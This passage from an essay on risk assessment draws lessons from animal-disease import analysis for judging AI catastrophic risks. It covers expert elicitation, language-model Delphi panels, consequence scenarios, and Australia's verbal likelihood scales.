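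The result is slightly better evidence that the experts did not greatly underestimate the risk. If the true risk had been 84%, twice their estimate, the chance of a quiet period would have been only 16%, so the outcome favours their estimate over 84% by about 3.6 to 1.

The 2022 estimates run until 2027, and the disease has since moved closer to Australia. The Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *National Lumpy Skin Disease Action Plan Progress Report 13* (2026) records that lumpy skin disease reached Bali in January 2026. According to Condon, the virus took about six months to travel from northern Sumatra to the eastern end of Java, then another three years to cross to Bali. Forecasts of those steps would have tested the experts sooner than waiting for an outbreak in Australia. If an expert had expected the virus in Bali by the end of 2023, the error would have been clear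 two years before the first five-year period ended.

### One insect or several

For lumpy skin disease, the government also commissioned a model from Ausvet, a veterinary consultancy. It covers insects that blow across the sea or travel on ships, and assumes that the virus is permanently established throughout South-East Asia, Timor-Leste and Papua New Guinea. The Department of Agriculture's *Improving our understanding of the risks of LSD incursions via non-regulated pathways* (2023) reports that the model gave a lower risk than previously thought. However, Ausvet's estimates ranged from one incursion every few years to one in more than 10,000 years, depending on how many infectious insects must bite an animal to infect it.

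A simplified calculation shows why the number of bites needed to infect a cow matters so much. Suppose that an average of 0.01 infectious insects land on a given cow, and that they arrive independently. The chance that at least one lands is about 1 in 100, at least two about 1 in 20,000, and at least three about 1 in 6 million. If the virus arrived every five years when one bite was enough, it would arrive about every 1,000 years if two were needed, and about every 300,000 years if three were needed. But if the wind delivers insects in groups of five that all settle on the same cow, requiring three bites instead of one makes no difference.

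The experts' 28% over five years corresponds to about one incursion every 15 years. It isn't directly comparable with the model's estimate, since the experts considered every route and the model was based on a more widespread virus. But the experts must also have had some view on how many bites it takes, which can't be recovered from the 28%. Two participants could have given the same estimate even if one expected few insects but thought a single bite was enough, while the other expected many insects but thought several bites were necessary.

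The model was more useful for deciding what to do next. It identified the number of bites as something a laboratory could investigate. It also showed that the risk from windborne insects was highest on the Tiwi Islands and the coast east of Darwin from December to March, so vets know where and when to look. Most of this would hold even if the estimate of overall risk were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

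CEBRA has also developed a method that combines the two approaches. Experts supply the inputs, see the risk that the model calculates from them, and may then revise their answers. An expert who had casually assumed that one bite is enough might reconsider after seeing that this implies an incursion every few years. But experts could also adjust the inputs until they get the total they had in mind at the start, so the analyst should keep and publish both the original and the revised inputs.

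One AI counterpart to the insect question might be how many separate laboratory skills an amateur trying to make a biological weapon lacks and a model could supply. A model that teaches one skill could make a large difference if that is the only one missing, but may hardly matter if the amateur lacks six. Researchers could study this directly by watching where amateurs fail.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

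For a 2025 report, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked biologists, biosecurity specialists and skilled generalist forecasters about such weapons. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% assuming AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell to 0.4% if, in addition, developers had to protect their models and DNA suppliers had to screen their orders.

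Nobody can check the 1.5% estimate soon. Even if it is right, there is an 86% chance that ten years will pass without such an epidemic, compared with 97% for the baseline. But the experts also predicted when AI would match the virologists, and that forecast can already be checked. Most expected it to happen after 2030, but a model had done so by the time the report came out, so they were off by at least five years. By the experts' own reasoning, the higher risk already applied.

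This doesn't show that 1.5% is too low, because the experts were mostly biologists, and someone can misjudge the pace of AI while understanding epidemics well. It does suggest that one panel shouldn't be asked about both. With the conditional form, a reader can keep the biologists' estimate of what happens if a model passes the test and discard their guess about when one will.

### Language models on the panel

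Panels of human experts are slow, and an AI assessment may go out of date several times a year. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) therefore replaces the experts with five copies of a language model, each told to play a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Another agent runs the Delphi rounds.

Lorenz and Fritz could not check the estimates that matter most, such as an attacker's chance of success, so they tested the method on published scores of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one score and asked the panel to predict it from the rest. Panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, whereas guessing the mean of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.91 to 0.98. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks,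 the predictions became nearly worthless.

These are good results for filling in a missing value among known ones. Estimating values for a release decision is harder, because a new frontier model is often better than anything the panel has seen. On one benchmark, the panel's largest error was for an agent that outperformed every agent it had been shown. The dependence on names is also a concern, because a model that nobody outside the company has used has no reputation for the panel to draw on.

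Lorenz and Fritz then used language models to repeat earlier studies of human experts. In one of these studies, two human panels had estimated how likely an attacker with AI help was to develop working malware, and their answers differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 differed from one of those panels by only 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1 by 12.8. This is encouraging, but coming close to one panel is a weak test when the panels themselves disagree that much. In SaferAI's ransomware study, the language models came close to the human medians on most probabilities but diverged on the number of attackers and attempts. Both models' estimates of how much melting ice sheets would add to sea level by 2050 under strong warming were about half the human median.

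The method's main advantage is that it is easy to repeat, without having to reconvene a panel of human experts. In the ransomware study, the language models gave surprisingly low values for the size of a ransom payment. The instructions listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and a typical payment of $550,000. The models' written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had started from the product, $165,000, though the question concerned only victims who pay. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, and GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median.

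Five copies of a model provide less independent information than five experts. On the ransomware questions, copies playing different roles differed by 2.4 percentage points before they saw each other's answers and by 0.5 points afterwards. Two different models playing the same role differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.9, five copies provide only as much information as 1.1 independent experts, and their close agreement is a poor guide to how uncertain the answer is. In the benchmark tests, the ranges they gave contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time.

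A developer could reduce this problem by getting estimates from several companies' models and reporting an uncertainty range at least as wide as the gap between those estimates. It could update the estimates whenever its model changes, and ask human experts to check the few inputs that affect the result most. It shouldn't rely only on its own model to judge that model's successor, because the two may share blind spots.

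### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

All these methods produce a probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a probability may be the wrong thing to ask for with AI catastrophes. P(doom) is popular shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity. In one study that Lohn discusses, a group of sceptics put the chance at 0.1% and a group of concerned experts put it at 25%.

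Lohn explains the alternative with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. The difference between these values measures your ignorance about the hidden sides. If you had seen all six sides, both would equal the ordinary probability.

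An expert can likewise split their view of a catastrophe into evidence for it, evidence against it and ignorance, which must add up to 1. Lohn calculates a probability by leaving out ignorance and dividing the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence for and against. An expert with 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance then has a probability of 25%, as does one with 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance. The first knows a good deal and thinks catastrophe is fairly unlikely, while the second knows almost nothing. The second might even agree with people whose probability is far lower about the strength of the evidence for catastrophe, and disagree only about the evidence against it.

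This distinction is useful, but turning it back into a probability requires another assumption. If the second expert divides the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the probability is 49.9%. For the die, scaling up the sides already seen gives 33%, and dividing the hidden sides equally gives 42%. The 25% probability therefore depends almost entirely on how the expert treats what they do not know.

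Such choices also affect the result of combining experts. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% sure of catastrophe. Their combined Belief can be anywhere from 3% to 32%, depending on what the rest of each expert's weight represents and how conflict is handled. If the rest is ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, and their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, agree on no catastrophe with 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and conflict over the remaining 0.29. One standard rule drops the conflict and rescales, which gives a Belief of 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Another counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves Belief at 0.03 and raises Plausibility to 0.32.

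Ordinary probabilities have a similar problem. The plain average of the sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% is about 12.6%. Logarithmic pooling, which Lohn suggests for experts who have seen the same evidence, multiplies the two groups' odds and takes the square root, which gives a probability of about 1.8%. Anyone who publishes a combined figure for AI risk should say which method produced it, because the choice changes the answer sevenfold here.

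An official still has to decide what to do with these numbers. A Plausibility of 99.7% could justify banning almost any new technology, while a Belief of 0.1% would rarely justify a ban. Import law offers one way to act without enough evidence, by letting a country take provisional measures while it seeks more. Lohn's split between Belief and Plausibility would show when such measures apply. A model needs better safeguards or should stay unreleased if there is strong evidence that it is dangerous, but if the main problem is missing evidence, it needs more tests, perhaps with limited access in the meantime.

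Biosecurity researchers were considering these ideas by 2008, when CEBRA's predecessor published a report on whether probability was the only coherent approach to uncertainty. The project's researchers argued for using other methods as well. The Australian exercise of 2021 still collected probabilities, including optimistic and pessimistic ones. These ranges go some way towards separating confident views from uncertain ones, but most of the reporting left them out. Publishing them would require no new estimates and would probably achieve a good part of what Lohn wants.

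### Who counts as an expert

Experience and reputation are poor guides to who will estimate well. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the protocol to trials of treatments for rare diseases, cites a study in which neither years of experience nor publication record predicted accuracy. Hemming and colleagues consider past accuracy on closely related questions the best guide. Nobody has a track record of estimating catastrophes that have never happened, so an organiser has to find related questions with known answers.

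For AI, experts' accuracy could be checked against the results of forthcoming tests. Before a trial that compares amateurs with and without a model's help, the organiser could ask each expert how many in each group will complete a laboratory task. Before outside testers attack a new safeguard, the experts could predict how many attempts will succeed. The results would be known within weeks or months, and the organiser could then give more weight to the experts who predicted them well. Accuracy on such questions is better evidence of an expert's judgement than a job title, although it might not carry over to questions about a pandemic.

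Jiang and colleagues also limit what experts should estimate. Doctors who have used both the old and the new treatment can estimate how patients respond to each. If nobody has used the new one, Jiang and colleagues would ask only about the old one and leave the new treatment's effect to the trial. AI panels, however, often ask people to estimate the uplift from a model more capable than any they have used. A developer following the medical rule would ask police and security specialists how much harm attackers already cause, and measure the uplift in trials as far as it safely can. Some guesswork would remain, because no trial can have amateurs build a real weapon.

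Volunteers can also skew a panel, and may have skewed the ratings of the MIT repository's categories. Jiang and colleagues describe a trial with experts chosen at random from those eligible, and advise recording why people decline to take part.

They also recommend experts who have no part in the trial. This is awkward for frontier AI, because many of the people who know most about an unreleased model work for its developer and may own shares in the company. Excluding them would leave a panel that knows the model only from a summary. IDEA's separate rounds allow a compromise in which the developer's staff present their evidence and answer questions during the discussion, and outsiders make the estimates.

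## Consequences: from one outbreak to national and global loss

In the invented beef example, 100,000 carcasses had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of infecting a pig. How serious that is depends on what happens after the first pig falls ill, which analysts estimate in the consequence assessment. OIE classes sick animals, lost production and harm to human health as direct consequences. Indirect consequences include lost trade, damage to the environment, and the costs of surveillance, control and compensation. A causal process has to link each consequence to the exposure.

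### Three outbreaks and their costs

Pharo divides the work into three questions: which outbreaks could follow an introduction, how likely each one is, and what each would cost. For the beef, an analyst might answer like this:

| Outbreak (invented figures) | Chance, once a pig is infected | Cost | Chance × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vets stop it on the first few farms | 80% | $0.5 billion | $0.40 billion |
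| It spreads through one region | 17% | $3 billion | $0.51 billion |
| It spreads nationwide | 3% | $50 billion | $1.50 billion |

The last column adds up to an expected cost of $2.41 billion per introduction. Multiplying that by the 1 in 20,000 chance of an introduction gives about $120,000 for the whole trade, or $1.20 per carcass. The nationwide outbreak is the least likely of the three but accounts for over 60% of the total. Hardly any data exist to show whether its probability is 3%, as assumed here, or 6%. Using 6%, and lowering the probability of the smallest outbreak by the same three percentage points, would raise the expected cost by about 60%.

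The size of an outbreak depends largely on how fast the disease spreads and how soon somebody notices it. If the number of infected farms doubles every four days, an outbreak that starts on one farm will have reached 8 farms if vets discover it after 12 days and 64 if they discover it after 24. Pharo considers history a poor guide to the size of an outbreak, because most of the diseases that worry an importing country have never occurred there, and the countries that have had them may farm and trade quite differently.

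### When one case is enough

Of the 34 studies of disease introduction reviewed in *Quantitative risk assessment for infectious disease introduction in animal populations*, 32 lack a comprehensive consequence assessment. The studies cover consequences only for bovine tuberculosis and bovine viral diarrhoea, and only the Dutch tuberculosis model expresses them in money.

The reviewers also argue in defence that a detailed consequence assessment may be redundant if a single incursion of a disease would be devastating. Foot-and-mouth disease is an example. According to Pharo, one case in New Zealand would immediately close most export markets for its livestock products, and the country's central bank put the loss at more than US$4 billion in the first year, or about 4% of GDP. Later cases would close few additional markets. For diseases that don't threaten exports, the number of cases matters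 much more, since controlling a million outbreaks costs far more than controlling one.

Even for foot-and-mouth disease, the loss can vary widely. Kane's *Foot-and-mouth disease* describes the range for Australia, which exports about three-quarters of its livestock products. Even if vets control an outbreak within days, as Ireland's did, an exporting country can expect to wait at least 228 days for the United States to recognise it as free of the disease. Japan waited 774 days to resume trade with the United States. Australian government economists estimated that the worst case they modelled, an outbreak across several states, would cost A$80 billion over ten years, while smaller outbreaks would end sooner and cost much less. The first case therefore guarantees a large loss, and how much larger it gets depends partly on how quickly the outbreak is detected.

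Even officials who call any incursion unacceptable have to decide how small a chance of one to tolerate, and for that they need at least a rough idea of the loss it would cause. The reviewers accept that even simplified consequence assessments could be useful.

### Why forecasts of losses fail

Britain's contingency plans in 2001 assumed that no more than ten farms would have foot-and-mouth disease at once. At least 57 farms were infected before vets made the first diagnosis, according to the National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002). The ministry's "severe" scenario also assumed ten outbreaks, but with more farms at risk around each, according to the Lessons to be Learned Inquiry's *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001*. European planners' worst case was 13 outbreaks of about 150 cases each, or about 1,950 cases across the European Union in ten years, but Britain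 alone had 2,026 in seven months. MPs later called the failure to plan for other scenarios "a serious misjudgement", The Independent reported.

The virus had spread so far because sheep carried it around the country while showing few signs of illness. Pharo passes on an explanation for the sheep movements that New Zealand vets heard by word of mouth while helping in Britain. A European subsidy paid farmers for each breeding sheep, so some bought extra animals just before an official came to count them. Farmers traded these "bed and breakfast" sheep in market car parks without a paper trail, and large numbers moved around Britain. Buyers also inspected the animals' teeth to judge their age, which could have carried infected saliva from one sheep to the next.

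Pharo presents this as an anecdote, but the official inquiry supports part of it. The inquiry lists the subsidy as a possible reason for the number of sheep being moved that February, which the ministry first estimated at one million and soon revised to two million. It also found that nobody had collected data on sheep dealing. An analyst in 2000 could have known from official reports on earlier epidemics, going back to the 1920s, that animal movements matter, but could not have looked up how many there were.

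The costs were just as hard to foresee. The epidemic cost the public sector over £3 billion and private businesses over £5 billion. Farming and the food chain bore only £0.6 billion of the private loss, while tourism and related businesses lost between £4.5 billion and £5.4 billion. Closed footpaths and pictures of burning carcasses kept visitors away, so much of the damage came from the response to the disease. The Treasury nevertheless put the net cost to the economy at under £2 billion, because much of the money people didn't spend in the countryside went to other businesses. An analyst who reports a loss should therefore state whether it is a loss to particular people or to the country as a whole.

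On 20 May 2003, Canadian officials announced that a single cow had mad cow disease (BSE), and other countries immediately stopped importing Canadian beef. Canada had exported 47% of its beef production in 2002, according to the US Department of Agriculture. Poulin and Boame, of Statistics Canada, report that these exports were worth about C$4.1 billion that year and fell to virtually zero from June to August 2003.

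Pharo gives the loss as about US$11 million a day, which would have cost Canada about US$2.5 billion by the end of the year. The Canadian parliament's AGRI Committee later put lost beef and cattle exports in 2003 considerably lower, at an estimated C$1.8 billion. One reason is that the United States and then other countries partly lifted the ban, agreeing in September to admit boneless beef from young cattle, as Boame, Parsons and Trant describe. An analyst estimating the loss in May would have had to predict that political decision as well as the disease.

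The United States found its own first case that December, and the Japanese market for American beef collapsed overnight. Pharo sees some irony in this, because the United States had been among the first to ban Canadian beef. That ban had strengthened the impression that one case makes a country's beef dangerous, which neither expert opinion nor international standards supported.

In the 1970s, New Zealand government economists supported importing British sheep with a high risk of scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep. They calculated that the new breeds would be worth far more than scrapie would cost, even if it came in with them. Decades later, European officials worried that sheep with signs of scrapie might actually have BSE, which can kill people, so the same outbreak would have cost far more than their estimate. The economists may have been right about scrapie as people understood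 it at the time, and Pharo considers such a change in understanding impossible to predict.

### Fraud, computer worms and stolen weights

To estimate the total loss from some AI harms, an analyst needs little more than the number of cases and the average cost. If a model helps criminals carry out 10,000 frauds averaging $500, the victims lose $5 million. A single fraud cannot take more than the victim can pay or borrow, banks can sometimes refund the loss, and crime statistics provide a rough check on the estimate. SaferAI's method of multiplying the number of attackers, attempts, success rate and damage works well for such bounded harms.

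It works less well for harms that spread, such as those from a computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine. One successful attack could disable ten companies or ten thousand, depending on how fast defenders react, so the analyst needs separate scenarios, as for foot-and-mouth disease. The scenarios must also differ in size. Britain's severe scenario called for 235 government vets, but the ministry appointed over 2,500 temporary inspectors, and the shortage in the early weeks delayed the slaughter of infected animals. A developer that plans only for an attack on ten customers could be overwhelmed in the same way.

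Irreversible harms raise a different problem, because nobody can correct the decision after learning more. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring benefits worth $300 million, but there is a 10% chance that people will find a use for the model that causes $2 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so publishing has an expected net gain of $100 million. Suppose instead that the developer first offers the model only through its own servers for a year, which costs $50 million in lost benefits but reveals whether the dangerous use exists, and then publishes the weights only if it does not. The expected net gain is then 0.9 × $250 million, or $225 million, if withdrawing the model in the bad case leaves neither gain nor loss. If the year would reveal nothing, waiting would waste $50 million.

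The scrapie case suggests that such news can arrive long after the decision. Weights that are fairly harmless today could become dangerous when somebody writes better software for running AI agents with the same weights, and a year's wait would not protect against that.

If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compensate the victims or learn from the mistake. Any finite value placed on that loss is arbitrary, and an infinite value makes the expected loss infinite whenever the probability is above zero. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction then looks as bad as a one-in-ten chance, so the analyst has to report the probability itself rather than an expected loss.

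### The outages of November 2026

People's efforts to protect themselves from AI can also do damage. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a run of technical failures in the United States. Microsoft's email went down on 11 November, a fault in the aviation regulator's network grounded flights nationwide on 13 November, and JPMorgan Chase delayed payments on 16 November. The next day, the National Security Agency lost an internal network that carries classified messages.

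Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to patches for security flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that AI had helped find such flaws. The NSA mentioned only scheduled maintenance. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reported on 18 November that it was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw in question.

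The evidence for the other outages is weaker. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a newspaper report in which three anonymous sources said that bank executives and the NSA had privately blamed the outages on hurried patches for flaws found by AI. In public, the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or came from a cyberattack, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own.

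Such failures could become more common, though. According to Stanciuc, Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October, up from about 170 a year earlier. If one fix in 10,000 caused a serious outage (an invented rate), a batch of 170 would have a 1.7% chance of causing at least one, and a batch of 1,400 would have a 13% chance. Hurrying would also make each fix more likely to cause an outage.

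The OIE counts the cost of controlling a disease among its consequences, so the assessment of an AI model that finds software flaws should include outages caused by patching. An analyst who looked only at attacks would miss these outages, much as British planners gave little thought to tourism. The analyst should also count the attacks that the patches prevent, which may well outweigh a few days of disruption. Only the disruption that the model adds should be counted, because defenders must in any case patch the flaws that attackers can find with other models.

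### The same average, a different worst case

Expected loss can hide the difference between frequent small harms and a rare disaster. Suppose release A leads to fraud that costs between $60 million and $140 million a year, with an average of $100 million. Release B leads to $20 million of fraud a year, plus a 1% chance each year of a $2 billion attack and a 0.1% chance of a $60 billion attack, with never both in the same year. B's expected annual loss is also $100 million ($20 million + $20 million + $60 million).

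| Invented figures, per year | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $100 million | $100 million |
| Chance of losing more than $50 million | 100% | 1.1% |
| Chance of losing more than $1 billion | 0% | 1.1% |
| Chance of losing more than $10 billion | 0% | 0.1% |

The last three rows give the chance of exceedance, which is the probability that the loss is greater than a given amount. Plotting this probability for every amount x gives a curve, and the area under it equals the expected loss: E[L] = ∫₀^∞ P(L > x) dx. The curves for A and B have the same area but very different shapes. A looks worse at $50 million and B looks worse at $10 billion, so whoever decides which level of loss counts as catastrophic should do so before seeing the results.

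In about 99 years out of 100, B costs a fifth as much as A, so its record will probably make it look safer. But if companies release twenty models like B and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one $60 billion attack in ten years is about 18%. The money saved in years without an attack would not help much if the attack did damage that money can't repair.

The limit on what a developer can pay makes the problem worse. If the company behind B can pay at most $5 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is only about $45 million a year, even if the courts make it pay as much as it can. Other people bear the remaining $55 million of expected loss. A company choosing between the two releases would prefer B if it considered only its own losses.

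The chance of exceedance, such as the chance that a disaster kills more than 100,000 people, has the further advantage that analysts can estimate it without putting a monetary value on life. Analysts who do set such a value often base it on a person's earnings or on what people would pay to reduce a risk, and Pharo objects that both methods favour protecting the rich.

The estimate is still only as reliable as its inputs, which are least reliable for rare disasters. If the chance of the $60 billion attack were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, B's expected loss would fall to $46 million, less than half of A's. No available record could show which figure is right. This is another reason to report the chance separately, so that readers can see how much of B's $100 million rests on crime statistics and how much on judgement about a disaster that has never happened.

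### Where the first event settles the decision

AI developers could save a lot of work by adopting the veterinary shortcut of treating a single incursion as unacceptable. The shortcut suits severe harms whose first occurrence is nearly as bad as many. An engineered pandemic is the clearest example. A developer can decide to prevent one without knowing whether it would kill two million people or twenty million, and can concentrate on estimating how likely it is.

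The shortcut doesn't work for ordinary harms. Suppose one model would help criminals carry out 10,000 frauds a year and another a million. The chance of at least one fraud is almost 100% for both, so a rule against any incursion would ban both models without showing that one does a hundred times as much damage. The developer needs to know the number of cases and the harm each one causes.

Worms lie somewhere in between, because the harm from the first infected machine depends largely on whether defenders isolate it. As with the outbreak scenarios for beef, most of the expected loss may come from the least likely case, so the developer has to estimate how quickly defenders would notice and respond.

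The shortcut seems ideal for the theft of a model's weights, since the first thief can make unlimited copies and a second theft adds little. But the theft adds marginal risk only until people can download an equally capable model. If that takes six months, whether the theft is tolerable depends on what the thieves could do in that time. Extra fraud would be a bounded loss, but somebody may have enough time to start a pandemic.

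## Numbers or words: rating scales and the case against quantification

Pharo recalls that for some years after countries signed the SPS Agreement in 1994, people in the animal-health field generally believed that quantitative analysis would make import decisions objective and consistent. The Agreement itself seems to support quantification. It treats risk as likelihood combined with economic loss, so Pharo reasons that an assessed risk should be expressed as a sum of money.

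By 2006 much of that confidence had gone. Pharo, at New Zealand's biosecurity agency, and the Canadian analyst Murray published companion papers that year, and both gave a large role to describing risk in words. Murray, the milder of the two, considers words suitable for most assessments but would still use numbers for particular jobs, such as finding the critical step in a pathway or comparing two control measures. Pharo doubts that anyone can measure import risk as precisely as the Agreement's drafters seem to have imagined.

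### The case against numbers

Pharo objects that even a fairly simple model soon needs more data than anyone has. For example, researchers have rarely measured what a factory process does to a pathogen, or how often an inspector overlooks ants in a shipping container. More research does not reliably end the argument either, because in Pharo's experience the opponents of an import often respond to a new finding by moving on to another uncertainty.

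Missing data count against words as well as numbers. An analyst who rates the chance that animals eat imported food scraps as "low" has no more data than one who writes 10%. Missing data also matter less when one step is well understood. Murray gives the example of goat's cheese from a country with foot-and-mouth disease. Scientists know a good deal about how the virus survives in pasteurised milk, but almost nothing about how often animals eat discarded cheese. Suppose pasteurisation leaves live virus in at most one in ten million cheeses made from infected milk. Even if scraps from one cheese in ten reach a susceptible animal, the chance that such a cheese infects one is at most 1 in 100 million. The analyst needs only an upper limit for the scraps. If some strains of the virus tolerate heat, the limit for pasteurisation no longer holds and the figure for scraps matters a great deal.

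Pharo also argues that detailed models take a long time to build and are hard for others to review. Murray adds that they are no more objective than assessments in words, since the analyst still chooses which pathways to include, how finely to divide them, and which value and distribution to give each input. For Murray, objectivity comes from open documentation and peer review, whichever method the analyst uses. Reviewers should check, for example, that every run of a model gives a biologically plausible result.

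A reviewer can recalculate a number, but a paragraph that concludes the risk is "low" may leave nothing to recalculate. A big simulation can still hide a mistake from a busy reviewer. A short model with ten visible inputs is probably easier to review than either a long model or a long discussion.

Pharo's last premise is that validating biosecurity models is "clearly impossible". That is slightly too strong for rankings but close to true for absolute numbers. Verbal ratings are no easier to validate. If an analyst calls a disease "very unlikely" to arrive and it arrives, nobody can tell whether the analyst was wrong unless the phrase has a stated range.

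The three premises therefore show that numerical estimates of import risk deserve little trust, but they don't show that verbal ratings deserve more. The better argument for verbal ratings is that they take little effort and don't look more precise than they are. The way an analyst presents a number can also mislead. Murray points out that one outbreak per 50 million kilograms of a product sounds like a tiny risk, but it means an outbreak every five years if the country imports 10 million kilograms a year.

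### The reactor study of 1975

SaferAI's researchers, who want numbers for AI risk, point to nuclear power, where regulators instead moved towards quantification. American regulators used to argue that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a molten core in a large reactor could breach those barriers. The regulators then had to argue that such accidents were extremely unlikely, which required probabilities.

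WASH-1400, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, was the first systematic estimate of the risk of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the Commission rejected some of the study's findings in 1979. But the analysts had written down their assumptions, so critics could dispute a particular failure rate instead of the whole idea. The analysts had also found that much of the danger came from seemingly minor faults rather than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 began with seemingly minor faults. The Commission later set a benchmark of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

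Murray and the defenders of WASH-1400 largely agree that outsiders should be able to examine and challenge each part of an analysis, but they disagree about whether numbers help. WASH-1400 suggests that numbers do help, even when the final figure is wrong, but only if the analyst publishes the inputs. If an AI developer publishes only the total risk, the number doesn't help outsiders examine the analysis.

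The data available on AI look more like those in animal health than those on nuclear reactors. A reactor consists of pumps, valves and pipes, and operators can record how often each one fails. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, note that nobody can divide an AI model into parts with known failure rates. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Reactors also stay in service for decades, which gives people time to check risk estimates against experience. A fleet of 400 that only just met the Commission's benchmark would have a case of core damage about every 25 years, whereas AI models go out of date long before a record of that length could build up.

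AI is closer to the reactor, though, in that a developer can attack its own safeguards thousands of times before release and count the failures. A vet cannot run a similar test by sending infected carcasses through the port. Developers should therefore be able to give numbers for the steps they can test. For steps they cannot test, such as how many people would attempt an attack, they are in Pharo's position and can justify only a wide range.

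### Australia's six words

If analysts are going to use words, the words need definitions. Australia has one of the most explicit sets, which its agriculture department, DAFF, currently applies to plants. DAFF's *Detailed method for a plant import risk analysis* (2026) gives each of six likelihood words an indicative range:

| Word | Meaning | Indicative probability |
|---|---|---|
| High | Very likely | 70% to 100% |
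| Moderate | Even likelihood | 30% to 70% |
| Low | Unlikely | 5% to 30% |
| Very Low | Very unlikely | 0.1% to 5% |
| Extremely Low | Extremely unlikely | 1 in a million to 0.1% |
| Negligible | Almost certainly will not occur | Below 1 in a million |

The analyst rates four steps: whether the pest arrives with the goods, whether it then reaches a host plant, whether it establishes itself, and whether it spreads. A rule table combines the ratings two at a time. High leaves the other rating unchanged, and Negligible makes the result Negligible. The other combinations are:

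| | Moderate | Low | Very Low | Extremely Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Moderate** | Low | Low | Very Low | Extremely Low |
| **Low** | Low | Very Low | Very Low | Extremely Low |
| **Very Low** | Very Low | Very Low | Extremely Low | Extremely Low |
| **Extremely Low** | Extremely Low | Extremely Low | Extremely Low | Negligible |

Two steps rated Moderate combine to Low because 50% of 50% is 25%, which falls in the Low range. This is right only on average, since two steps at 65% give 42%, which is still Moderate. If every value between 30% and 70% is equally likely for both steps, the rule rates the combination too low about 27% of the time.

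In DAFF's own worked example, the likelihood of arrival is Low, reaching a host is Moderate, establishment is High and spread is Very Low. Combining Low with Moderate gives Low, combining that with High still gives Low, and combining that with Very Low gives Very Low. Multiplying the lower ends of the four ranges instead gives a probability of about 1 in 95,000, and multiplying the upper ends gives about 1 in 95. Multiplying the midpoints gives 0.19%, which is also Very Low but not far above the 0.1% boundary with Extremely Low.

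To rate the consequences, the analyst scores six kinds of impact from A to G, including damage to plants, lost trade and the cost of eradication. Each score depends on how serious the impact is and whether it is local, district-wide, regional or national. Further rules combine the six scores into one word. These rules are rather insensitive to how many impacts score highly. A pest with one E and five As has Moderate consequences, and so does a pest with five Es and a D.

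A second matrix then joins likelihood to consequence. These are its four most important columns:

| Likelihood | Low consequences | Moderate consequences | High consequences | Extreme consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High or Moderate** | Low | Moderate | High | Extreme |
| **Low** | Very Low | Low | Moderate | High |
| **Very Low** | Negligible | Very Low | Low | Moderate |
| **Extremely Low** | Negligible | Negligible | Very Low | Low |
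| **Negligible** | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Very Low |

Australia accepts a risk of Very Low or less and requires control measures for anything higher. If the pest in the worked example has High consequences, the risk is Low and the exporter must reduce it. If the likelihood were Extremely Low instead, the risk would be Very Low and the fruit could enter without extra measures. When every value in the four ranges is equally likely, the multiplied probability falls below the upper limit of Extremely Low about a third of the time. The exporter's obligations may therefore depend on a difference in probability that the verbal ratings cannot express.

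The method is still much better than an undefined "low", because two analysts who disagree can find the step on which they differ, and an exporter can see which rating has to change. The Department of Agriculture and Water Resources' *Biosecurity Import Risk Analysis Guidelines 2016* (2016), which cover animals as well as plants, also include a risk estimation matrix.

### How the drawing changes the rating

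One fault of the rule table is that, unlike with multiplication, the result can depend on the order in which the ratings are combined. Suppose spread is High for two pests. For the first, arrival and reaching a host are both Low, and establishment is Very Low. Low and Low make Very Low, and Very Low with Very Low makes Extremely Low. For the second, arrival is Very Low, while reaching a host and establishment are both Low. Very Low and Low make Very Low, and the second Low leaves it there. Both pests have the same four ratings in a different order, and the product of the midpoints is about 0.07% for each. Yet if the consequences are High, the first pest needs no measures and the second one does.

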